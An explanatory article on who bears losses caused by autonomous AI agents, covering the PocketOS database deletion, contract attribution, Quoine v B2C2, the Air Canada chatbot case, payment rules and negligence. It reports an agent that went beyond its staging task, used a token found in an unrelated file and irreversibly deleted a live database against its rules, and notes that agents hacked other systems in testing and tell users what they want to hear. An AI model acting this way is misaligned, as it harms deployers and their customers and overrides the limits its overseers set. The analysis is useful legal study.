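# Liability, insurance and records for losses caused by autonomous AI agents

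## Who can be made to pay when an AI agent causes a loss

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through software tools to pursue a goal someone has given it, with limited human supervision. Businesses use agents to buy goods, answer customers, send email, and write and run code. Some of those actions cost somebody money, such as when an agent deletes a file the business needed or sends one client's records to another. The actuary James Li writes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that no jurisdiction treats an AI agent as a legal person and that the law attributes its actions to its owner. Nobody can sue the agent, and it owns nothing it could pay with, so the loss stays with whoever suffered it unless a contract, a claim for harm, a statute or an insurance policy moves it to another person or company. An incident from April 2026 shows how each of those routes works and where it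 tends to fail.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental businesses use for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent was working in the company's staging environment, a test copy of its systems. The agent was Anysphere's Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted the next day by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives his account. The agent ran into a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. To do that it needed an API token, which works as a key to another company's software, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete volumes. The volume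 held the production database, the live one on which customers depended, and the agent deleted it with one request in nine seconds.

Railway's ordinary backups were stored on the same volume, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails, and he also contacted lawyers.

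*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, ABC News, 2026) reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, making contact with Crane that weekend. The restoration was apparently complete, according to *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Railway had kept separate disaster backups offsite. The remaining losses were a weekend of disruption, many hours of manual work, and any bookings and goodwill the rental businesses had lost in the meantime. Crane's post gives no figure for these losses.

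The two companies that have commented disagree about the cause. Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had used a token with full permissions on an old endpoint that lacked the delay Railway normally puts on deletions. Crane had already complained in his post that every Railway token carried full permissions and that the company gave no warning of this. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, answers that customers could already limit a token to one project, or to one environment within it, though he concedes that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious. Both companies may be partly right. A token limited to staging would probably have stopped the deletion, but Abdelwahab's list includes no ordinary token limited to one kind of operation, such as managing domains, which is what Crane thought he had made. Abdelwahab also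 concedes that the dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion while the API gave them none, a gap Railway has since closed.

Tom's Hardware could find no statement from Anysphere or Anthropic by the time the data was restored. Anthropic also had not answered Live Science's request for comment for its article *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

### The parties, and whose loss it was

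Five kinds of party appear in this case, and most agent incidents involve a similar cast.

| Role | In the PocketOS case | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Anthropic | How it trained the underlying model |
| Agent builder | Anysphere, maker of Cursor | The tools, standing instructions and limits around the model |
| Cloud host | Railway | What a token could do, how fast a deletion took effect, where backups lay |
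| Deployer | PocketOS | The task, the project's own rules, the files and credentials within the agent's reach |
| Deployer's customers | Car rental businesses | Nothing about the agent |

Insurers call PocketOS's own costs, such as staff time and any subscribers who leave, a first-party loss. If a rental business claims compensation from PocketOS, insurers call that a third-party loss, because the harm fell on someone outside the policy and the policyholder may have to pay for it. The term "third party" on its own is narrower here and means a person who is harmed by an agent and has no contract with its deployer or its makers. The driver left without a car is a third party in this sense, but the rental business is not, because it buys its software from PocketOS.

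These positions determine which rules apply. PocketOS accepted terms to use Cursor and Railway, and those terms govern most of what it could recover from either company. A rental business has terms with PocketOS but usually none with the companies further up the chain. The driver accepted none of these terms, and a clause between PocketOS and Anysphere cannot take away the driver's rights.

### Four routes for a loss

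A contract can set who bears a loss, and the vendor usually writes the contract for software sold online. Under Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, a user who turns on automatic code execution accepts all the risks, including data loss. The terms also cap Anysphere's liability at the greater of $100 or the fees the customer paid in the previous six months. If PocketOS had been paying $200 a month, it could recover at most $1,200, and none of that could be for lost profits. The user also promises to cover Anysphere's losses from claims that arise from misuse of the product (an indemnity).

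Whether those terms decide the PocketOS case depends on facts missing from Crane's post. If PocketOS had a separately negotiated master agreement, that agreement applies instead. The clause on automatic execution applies only if someone at PocketOS had switched the feature on. The broader allocation of risk predates the incident. *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) reported in June 2025 that Cursor's terms made users bear all risks of relying on its AI suggestions.

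Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026), which covers large customers, also makes customers responsible for their own backups, rules out damages for the loss, interruption or recovery of data, and caps other damages at twelve months' fees. A small firm such as PocketOS may well have been on different terms. If similar terms did apply, PocketOS would have had almost nothing to claim for once its data was recovered, because the agreement also excludes extra labour and lost business. The limits do not apply to fraud, wilful misconduct or gross negligence, which means extreme carelessness. A claimant would have to argue that it was grossly negligent for a host to let one unconfirmed request erase a live database and the backups its customers could see.

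Someone who has no contract with the defendant, or whose contract leaves the claim open, can sue for the harm itself. The usual ground is negligence, meaning that the defendant owed the claimant reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused the loss. The conduct of several parties could support such a claim. PocketOS kept a powerful token in a file the agent could read. Railway's API deleted production data immediately. Anysphere's documentation, as Crane quotes it, advertised guardrails that could stop destructive actions. The standard of reasonable care is still changing. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz warns that conduct which seems reasonable today may look negligent once industry standards are settled, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026).

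Strict liability applies even when the defendant took care. Its familiar use is for defective products, where the injured person must prove the defect and the harm it caused. Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong committed by someone acting on one's behalf, as when a delivery company pays for a crash its driver caused on the job. This doctrine does not fit an AI agent, because it requires a wrongdoer and software cannot commit a wrong in the legal sense. Li cites the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who offer a more direct way to hold the same defendants liable. They argue that because an agent has no intentions, responsibility belongs to the people or companies it acts for.

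California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, removes a defence. According to PYMNTS, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI itself caused the harm. If California law governed the dispute, neither PocketOS nor Anysphere could answer a rental business's claim by saying that Cursor had acted alone. The rental business would still have to establish negligence or some other ground for its claim. Regulators may also act under statutes. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, said in a September 2026 speech that he would resist treating AI tools as if they were people and would use the agency's existing powers. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, reports the speech and cautions that no rule or court decision yet supports it.

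Insurance works differently, because the insurer pays for a loss it had no part in causing. Four terms determine whether it pays and how much. The trigger is the event that must happen before the policy pays. The deductible is the first part of the loss, which the policyholder bears. The limit is the most the insurer will pay, and a policy may set a lower sublimit for one kind of loss. An exclusion removes a kind of loss from cover, and some insurers now write exclusions for AI. For example, a policy might have a $5 million limit, a $500,000 sublimit for AI losses and a $50,000 deductible. If an agent causes an $800,000 loss, the insurer pays only the $500,000 sublimit, even though the loss is far below the $5 million limit, and the policyholder bears the remaining $300,000.

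A cyber policy might not have covered PocketOS's loss, because such policies tend to assume an intruder. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) uses this case as an example. The company's own agent deleted records with a valid credential, so there was no attacker and possibly no insured event. That is a commentator's reading of typical wording, and a particular policy could differ. An insurer that pays will usually take over its policyholder's claims against the other companies, but its recovery is then limited by the same liability caps that would have applied to the policyholder.

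Together, these routes leave the deployer most exposed. Its customers can claim against it, its vendors owe it little under their standard terms, and its insurer may owe it nothing. In this chain the deployer is also a small business. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it owns too little to pay the damages it might owe. A rental business with a large, well-proved claim against such a company would still go unpaid.

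### Why agents fit existing law badly

Negligence cases usually start from something a person did. Nobody at PocketOS chose to delete the database, and nobody at Anysphere or Anthropic had reason to know the volume existed. A claimant has to point to earlier decisions, such as where to keep a token or whether to delay a deletion, and show that a careful company would have foreseen trouble from them.

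Different companies made those decisions, and the loss would not have happened without all of them. Without the token in the file, or with a 48-hour delay on the API, a mistaken attempt to delete the volume would have done little damage. Each company can therefore truthfully say that another could have prevented the loss. Brinsa divides the decisions among developers, who set the agent's instructions and defaults; deployers, who supply credentials and decide which systems it can reach; and users, who make the immediate request. A harmless request can still end in damage if the developer and deployer were careless, which seems to be what happened here with a routine task in staging.

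Computer intrusion law applies when someone gets in without permission, but Railway's system authenticated the deletion request and, as Abdelwahab says, treated it like any command from a script. Brinsa observes that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had. The project's rules suggest that the deletion was not authorized, but the token's permissions suggest that it was. Crane had not told the agent to delete anything or given it the token for that purpose, but he had let it work where the token happened to be. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a similar case, in which an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season from it. Agents that break into a stranger's systems, as OpenAI's did during testing in the summer of 2026, raise a different problem, but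 *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) says that nobody is sure who is liable there either.

### The records that decide it

Most of these arguments turn on facts that only records can supply, and three kinds matter most.

An action log records what an agent did so that others can check it later. Its basic entry is the tool call, a single request by the agent to outside software. In the PocketOS case, the most important entry would give the time of the deletion request, the volume to be deleted, the token used and Railway's response. An authorization record is proof of who allowed the agent to do what, within what limits and until when. Here it would cover who created the token, what the token permitted, and whether anyone had switched on automatic execution, which Anysphere's clause depends on. A provenance record is proof of what the agent ran on: the model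 version, the instructions, the tools and the outside content it had read. It would help determine whether the fault lay with Anthropic's model, Anysphere's product or PocketOS's own set-up.

Crane published the deletion command but could offer less evidence of the agent's instructions. He wrote that the rules the agent quoted were "consistent with" Cursor's documented wording and his own project's rules, but he did not provide a copy of the instructions actually loaded that afternoon. Li regards such thin records as half of the difficulty in insuring agents. The other half is that the same agent may behave differently the next time, so running it again may not show what happened.

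The agent's own explanation of the deletion is the most widely quoted piece of evidence and the weakest. When Crane asked it to explain itself, it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This would help show what kind of failure occurred if it accurately described the agent's processing before the request, but the model generated the text afterwards, in reply to an unhappy user. Live Science notes that such systems produce language from patterns in their training and the current conversation, and that earlier studies have found agents telling users what they want to hear. To establish what happened during the nine seconds, a court or an insurer would do better to use Railway's record of the request and a trace, which is an ordered record of the run's inputs, tool calls and results, saved while the agent was running.

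## Deciding whether an agent's purchase or promise binds the person behind it

The PocketOS agent destroyed data, but an agent can also cost its user money by agreeing to things. It may order the wrong goods, pay ten times the usual price, or tell a customer about a refund that does not exist. Contract law determines whether the other side can hold the user to the deal, and it had rules for machines that make deals long before language models existed. Different rules govern getting the money back from a bank or card issuer, so a user can lose against the merchant and still win against the bank, or the reverse.

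### Contracts that no person read

In the United States, the starting point is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), a model statute. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. UETA calls software that acts without a person reviewing each step an "electronic agent", although under the Act such software is a tool and not an agent in law (a person who acts for another). Under Minnesota's version of section 14, published in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew what the software was doing or looked at the terms. An electronic agent can also make a contract with an individual. In both cases, ordinary contract law determines the terms. A buyer therefore cannot escape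 an order by showing that nobody read it, but keeps any defence that would exist if a person had placed it.

Under the federal E-SIGN Act, which also applies in New York, a court similarly may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. The Act leaves it to other law to decide when an action is attributable.

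The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 to try to fill this gap, and published it with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law is a template that countries can enact. It expressly covers non-deterministic systems, which, like AI agents, can give different outputs for the same input. Article 5 protects automated contracts in much the same way as the American statutes. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing a system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. The guide's factors for identifying that person include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user cannot disown an action merely because they did not know about it or expect it. If a company's purchasing agent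 orders 1,000 chairs instead of 100, the order is attributed to the company, even if the agent runs on another firm's servers.

Attribution only identifies the person behind the order. The company may still have a legal reason to refuse the chairs.

### Authority when the agent is software

One such reason is that whoever placed the order had no authority to do so. In agency law, actual authority is the permission the principal (the person represented) gave, as the legal agent reasonably understood it. Apparent authority comes from what the principal showed to outsiders. If a company makes someone its purchasing manager, suppliers may assume that the manager can buy ordinary supplies. A private instruction to spend no more than $500 does not affect a supplier who doesn't know about it.

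These rules depend on a relationship in which an agent consents to act for someone else, the principal, and owes that principal loyalty and care. A language model cannot enter this relationship because it cannot consent or owe duties, and if it overspends, the principal cannot sue it for disobedience. UNCITRAL's guide accordingly describes automated systems as tools without a will or legal personality. It leaves agency law in place for people who use those tools on someone else's behalf, such as an employee who runs an AI purchasing agent for an employer.

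Apparent authority adapts to software fairly well because it depends on what the principal did and what the third party reasonably believed, not on the agent's consent. A user who connects a shopping agent to a store account with a saved card gives the store some reason to believe the agent is allowed to buy things. Actual authority is harder to adapt because it depends partly on how the agent understood its instructions. A court could instead ask how a reasonable reader would have understood them.

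If a purchase exceeds a spending limit that the merchant did not know about, the user has to honour it whether the court treats the software as a tool or as something like a legal agent. The two approaches can lead to different results if the merchant did know. Under agency law, the software then had no authority to make the purchase, so there is no contract. A court that treats the software as a tool would have to turn to other law, most obviously the law of mistake.

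### Quoine v B2C2 and the ten-bitcoin price

The fullest judicial treatment of mistake in contracts made between computer programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed about 98% of the market-making orders on it, which are standing offers that let other users trade at any time. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that placed those orders. The program lost its outside price feed and stopped making new offers to trade Ethereum for Bitcoin, and the old offers ran out over the next six days.

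With so few offers left, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed Ethereum could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought Ethereum for them at the best price available, which came from a trading firm called B2C2. B2C2's software needed a price even when the market was empty, so a director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback of 10 bitcoin per Ethereum. The market rate was about 0.04. Thirteen trades went through at roughly 250 times that rate, and B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 Ethereum. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on a term that made filled orders irreversible, and Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake.

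The court ruled four to one for B2C2 on the contract claim. The majority did not see it as an obstacle that neither side knew in advance that the trades would happen. It drew on a 2007 English case in which insurers had to honour policies that software had issued without their knowledge.

Quoine's argument from mistake failed for two reasons. At common law, a mistake can void a contract only if it concerns a term of the contract, and the customers had been wrong about how the exchange would behave. The other side must also have known of the mistake. Singapore courts can also grant relief when the other side should have known and behaved unconscionably, but the majority found neither. A program has no knowledge, so the court had to decide which person's knowledge counted. It chose the programmer's, because B2C2's program was deterministic. It always gave the same output for the same input,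 and so did only what Boonen had set it to do. The court asked whether Boonen had set the price knowing, or with reason to know, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept it, and had meant to take advantage. The trial judge had found that Boonen mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect the firm if something unexpected happened. Boonen emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown", but the court counted only what Boonen knew up to the moment of each trade.

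Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought this test artificial because it required a programmer to foresee that every trade at a given price would be somebody's error. Mance, who described computers as "outworkers, not overlords", would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. The email showed that Boonen had recognized the error at once.

The dissent looks stronger when the software is an AI agent. Nobody programs a language model to offer a particular price, and the user and the companies behind the agent may never have thought about the deal in dispute. The majority limited its reasoning to deterministic programs, and *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* addresses non-deterministic ones. Part of the majority's test still applies to AI agents, because the court also considered what the person running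 a program learned before the contract was complete. A merchant who notices that buyers' agents keep misreading a price, and leaves the listing up to profit from it, could lose under either the majority's approach or the dissent's.

Under Article 8 of the Model Law, a party may not rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected the action and the party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. This test does not require identifying a programmer. UNCITRAL made the article optional, partly because some participants feared that it would interfere with national contract law. Businesses can also agree on their own rule beforehand. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for such agreements, though the European Law Institute has not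 yet approved them.

### Air Canada's chatbot

A company's agent can also mislead a customer without making any contract. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that said passengers could not claim it after travelling. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days. Air Canada did not refund the difference, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

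Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It did not explain this position, which would be surprising even if applied only to human staff. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took it to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

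The ruling is a weak basis for a general rule. Rivers decided the case on written submissions, under rules that let the tribunal accept evidence a court might exclude. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. The airline gave no information about how the chatbot worked. It also relied on its tariff (its conditions of carriage) without supplying the relevant part, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether a properly proved disclaimer would have protected the airline. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, wrote to fellow academics days after the ruling that it was a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis.

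The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on and loses money as a result. Moffatt won because buying tickets in reliance on the chatbot's answer had caused a loss. A customer who read the same answer but bought nothing would have had no loss to claim for, and would have needed to show that the answer was a contractual promise. Rivers did not decide whether it was one.

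### When a payment counts as unauthorized

A consumer whose agent has bought the wrong thing may go to the bank before arguing with the merchant. In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from a consumer's account. Under the definition quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The consumer loses at most $50 on such a transfer if they report it within two business days, and at most $500 after that. If they miss a 60-day deadline, there is no limit on their losses from later transfers.

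According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the law presumes that a transfer is authorized if the consumer gave an agent the credentials to make payments, even if the agent then did something the consumer never intended. The rule comes from cases between people. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) describes an example from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation E, in which a consumer lends a card to a relative or co-worker. If the borrower spends more than agreed, the consumer is liable for the whole amount until the bank is told that the borrower may no longer use the card.

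Lawyers and banks disagree about whether this example covers software. Goodwin considers the question largely settled between user and bank, whether the helper is a human or an AI. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), which represents retail banks, says it is uncertain how existing rules apply to agent payments. Chargeflow, which handles payment disputes for merchants, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026.

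Even so, Regulation E is hard to read in the consumer's favor. If the agent, or the company that runs it, is the "person" who started the transfer, the consumer gave that person access. If the agent is only a tool, the consumer arguably started the transfer. The consumer's case would be stronger if the agent had found the card details in an unrelated file, as the PocketOS agent found its token, because the consumer would not have handed them over. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) points to another possibility, since banks must also correct "incorrect" transfers. But a bank that sent exactly the sum the agent requested would probably answer that it had made no error.

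Credit cards come under Regulation Z, which treats use of a card as unauthorized if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. The cardholder then owes at most $50. Because apparent authority depends on what the merchant could reasonably believe, the merchant's knowledge matters here in a way it does not under Regulation E.

The card networks have moved faster than the regulators. Visa released a new framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026 (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*, 2026). Chargeflow reports that Visa's October edition requires an agent provider to verify the cardholder's identity, obtain consent, follow only criteria the cardholder has set, and keep order confirmations available for 120 days. The same edition makes the cardholder responsible for the provider's actions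 "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction" (quoted in TinyFish, *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*). Neither Visa nor Mastercard has a dispute category for purchases by agents. Visa's rule will matter when banks and merchants argue over a disputed charge, but a private network's rules cannot take away a cardholder's rights under federal law.

Britain and the European Union have proposals but no new rules yet. The UK Treasury's consultation on consent and liability for agent payments closed on 6 October 2026, and Chargeflow found no response by mid-November. The European Commission's Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November, would let consumers choose whether an agent must ask before every purchase, some purchases or none, but would leave the validity of the resulting contracts to national law. CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* had warned that existing EU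 rules provide little guidance on how the consumer, agent provider and trader should share the loss from a wrong purchase.

### A $500 limit and a $5,000 purchase

Suppose an American consumer tells a shopping agent to buy a laptop for no more than $500. The agent orders one for $5,000, the shop's normal price for that model. The consumer finds out the next day, reports it at once and wants to return the laptop unopened. The table shows the likely results. No court has yet tested them in a case involving an AI agent.

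| | The shop could not see the limit | The shop could see the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with the shop | User owes $5,000 | User owes nothing and returns the laptop |
| Claim on the bank, debit card | Probably fails | Probably fails; the user must recover from the shop |
| Claim on the issuer, credit card | Probably fails | Good argument that the user owes at most $50 |

If the limit existed only in the user's instructions, the shop received an ordinary order at its ordinary price from an agent with a working card. Apparent authority binds the user, as does the rule that attributes a tool's actions to the person who used it. Article 8 would not help the user, even in a country that had enacted it, because the shop had no reason to suspect that the order was unexpected. The user's remaining options are the shop's returns policy or a claim against the agent builder, whose contract may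 cap its liability.

If the order came with a signed payment mandate (a record of what the user approved) that included the limit, the shop could not reasonably believe that the agent had authority to spend $5,000. The shop would probably still lose if its software received the limit but never checked it, because apparent authority requires a reasonable belief and Article 8 covers what a party should have known. The user would not owe $500 either, because the shop never agreed to sell the laptop at that price.

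The law of mistake is a less reliable way to reach the same result. Under the reasoning in *Quoine*, the user was mistaken about how the agent would behave, not about a term of the sale. The Singapore judges cited an English case in which a company had to honour a settlement based on its own employee's miscalculation, even though the other side had noticed the error and kept quiet. A court that regards the agent as a tool would do better to read the order and the limit together, because a reasonable shop would see that the buyer had not agreed to pay $5,000.

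If the agent paid by debit card, a limit the shop could see helps the user's claim against the shop but probably not a claim against the bank, because the user gave the agent access and Regulation E does not depend on what the shop knew. The shop already has the $5,000, and the user may have to sue to get it back.

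## Claiming compensation for harm an agent has done

The buyer of the $5,000 laptop had a contract to argue about. According to Lawfare, an American claimant without one will usually sue in negligence, while manufacturers are subject to product liability, which is stricter. Some scholars would add a third ground, making the deployer liable for an agent's actions much as an employer is liable for its staff's.

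Courts have decided very few claims over what AI agents did. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported in October that few precedents settle who owes damages when an agent goes rogue or how careful its developer has to be. The Trump administration nevertheless prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. After Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's AI task force warned developers on 9 October that they must report incidents and remedy the harm, but it named no penalty. Lawyers have to reason from much older cases and from the nearest court rulings, which concern chatbots, such as Air Canada's, and software that screens job applicants.

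### What a negligence claim has to prove

A claimant must prove four elements, each on the balance of probabilities. In the hypothetical examples below, one of the car rental businesses sues PocketOS over the deleted database.

| Element | What the claimant must prove | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The defendant owed reasonable care to people in the claimant's position | PocketOS ran the booking system the business relied on |
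| Breach | A careful company would have acted differently | PocketOS left a powerful token where the agent could read it |
| Causation | The harm would not have happened without the breach, and was a foreseeable result of it | Without the token, the agent could not have deleted the volume |
| Loss | The claimant suffered a kind of harm that the law compensates | Lost bookings and staff time |

When deciding breach, American judges often weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would probably prevent. Suppose a 48-hour delay on deletions costs a cloud host $20,000 a year and removes a 1% annual chance of a $5 million loss. The expected loss is $50,000 a year, so a host that leaves out the delay looks careless. For agents, the 1% is hard to estimate because nobody has many years of accident records. Courts are working out the standard case by case, and Och (2026), in *Negligence &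 AI*, expects different jurisdictions to reach inconsistent answers. Och also advises companies to be cautious when they describe their commitment to AI best practices, presumably because a claimant can cite the description as the standard they failed to meet.

Causation is easier to prove for some safeguards than for others. If a claimant argues that Railway should have delayed deletions, anyone can work out what a delay would have done. It is harder to argue that Anthropic should have trained its model better, because the claimant has to show that the better model would not have sent the same request. That could require many test runs and an expert to interpret them, since even the existing model might act differently on a second run.

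Under negligence, a defendant that took every reasonable precaution owes nothing, even if its agent did serious damage. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as a way to govern foundation models, the general-purpose models on which agents run. But that defence concerns serious risks of physical injury, and the PocketOS deletion injured nobody.

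### When the kind of failure was foreseeable but the act was not

Defendants in agent cases will often say that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, gives the example of a hospital agent that schedules operations and wrongly moves a cardiac patient down the list, and the patient dies as a result. The developer could have foreseen that a scheduling agent might rank patients wrongly, but not which patient it would misrank, when, or why.

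Whether the death was foreseeable therefore depends on how the court describes it. Claimants will describe the general risk, while defendants will describe the exact chain of events. In the PocketOS case, a defendant could say that nobody expected an agent fixing a credential problem in staging to use a token meant for web domains to erase the live database. The rental business could answer that it was foreseeable that an agent with powerful credentials might delete the wrong thing.

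Existing law better supports the claimant's description, since courts have generally asked whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone could have predicted exactly how it happened. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) takes this view of AI. Gabriel Weil, whom Abungu also discusses, would likewise hold developers liable if the general risk was predictable, even if the specific harm was not. But Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet say what courts will do, and two judges could plausibly reach opposite conclusions about the same accident.

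Courts can consider foreseeability at the duty, breach and causation stages, and Abungu considers duty the most urgent problem. A judge usually decides whether a duty existed, and if the judge finds none, the case ends before a jury hears about the defendant's precautions. Abungu wants courts to accept broad categories of foreseeable harm at the duty stage, such as malfunction and misuse, and keep the detailed examination of the facts for breach and causation.

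The proposal rests on Abungu's argument that developers could have built systems that are easier to interpret but preferred accuracy and efficiency, so they should not benefit from the resulting unpredictability. This is persuasive if a more predictable design could have done the same job, but less so otherwise. It hardly applies to a deployer like PocketOS, which had no say in the model's design. The better argument against a deployer is that it decided how much access to give a system known to make mistakes.

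Juries may be less willing than judges to accept the defence that an agent's conduct was unforeseeable. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable, and as evidence that the company's safeguards were inadequate. Strictly, that inference goes too far. Agents are known to make mistakes, but a claimant still has to identify a reasonable precaution that the defendant failed to take.

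### Losses of money alone

American courts generally refuse damages in negligence for purely financial loss, meaning lost money that does not follow from an injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. This rule may defeat more claims than the foreseeability requirement, which gets most of the scholarly attention. If an agent in a warehouse crashes a forklift into a shop's stock, the shop can claim for the stock and usually for the lost profit on it. If the agent cancels the shop's deliveries by mistake, the shop generally cannot recover in negligence, because it has lost only money.

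The rule exists because financial harm spreads. When a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes in 2015, local businesses sued the gas company for lost income. The California Supreme Court rejected the claims in 2019. The losses were foreseeable, but the court saw no workable way to decide which businesses, at what distance, should be able to recover.

Some courts make an exception if the defendant had a special relationship with the claimant, for instance because the whole purpose of the work was to benefit that person. Negligent misrepresentation is another exception, which is why Jake Moffatt could recover the price difference from Air Canada without any injury or property damage. Customers can therefore sue more easily over an agent that gives them false information than over one that loses their bookings without telling them.

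A rental business might sue Anysphere or Railway, with which it has no contract. Most of what it lost is business and staff time. It could argue that its customer records were property that the deletion damaged, but courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property in such claims. It would also have to explain why the harm continued after Railway restored the records. Abungu's proposal would not help, because it covers only personal injury, which the law has long guarded against more strongly than harm to commercial interests.

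### Treating the deployer like an employer

An employer pays for its employees' mistakes even if it hired, trained and supervised them carefully. The claimant has to prove that the person who caused the harm was an employee, committed a wrong, and did so in the course of the job. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, defines an employee for this purpose as someone whose principal controls, or has the right to control, how they do the work.

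Like an employer, a deployer chooses the agent's task, can stop the work at any time, and takes the profit. If the law treats deployers and employers differently, a company can reduce its liability by replacing clerks with software. The company is automatically liable when a clerk carelessly sends one client's file to another, but when an agent does it, the client has to find a careless human decision, perhaps made months earlier.

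The objection remains that vicarious liability needs a wrongdoer and software cannot be one. Ayres and Balkin, the law professors whom Li cites, reply that the law often judges conduct by an objective standard, without asking what the actor intended or believed, and can apply that standard directly to the company that uses the agent. Under their approach, a court would make the company pay if the agent's action would have been careless for a human employee.

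This would make a real difference in the PocketOS case. An engineer who found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, without checking what the volume held, would be careless on almost any view. The rental business would therefore not have to show that PocketOS was careless in storing the token there, but it would still face the rule against recovering purely financial loss.

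The comparison with a human is harder to make where agents and people fail differently. An agent may read 10,000 contracts in an hour and misread one clause. A court could call that careless, because any lawyer would have caught the mistake, or reasonable, because no lawyer could have read the contracts so quickly with so few errors. The court would also have to decide when an agent has strayed so far from its task that the deployer should no longer be liable. Employers have a similar defence when an employee acts for private purposes, but that test is hard to apply to an agent, which has no private purposes.

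English law provides other grounds for liability in some of these cases. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes statements on how English law treats new technology, considers that an employer can be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses AI, though that case involves a human wrongdoer. Some organizations also owe duties that they cannot discharge by delegating the work. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary of the Taskforce's statement, a National Health Service trust could be liable for a fault in another company's diagnostic tool even if it took all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. The trust would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. Most businesses that deploy agents owe no such duty to the public.

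### Mobley v. Workday

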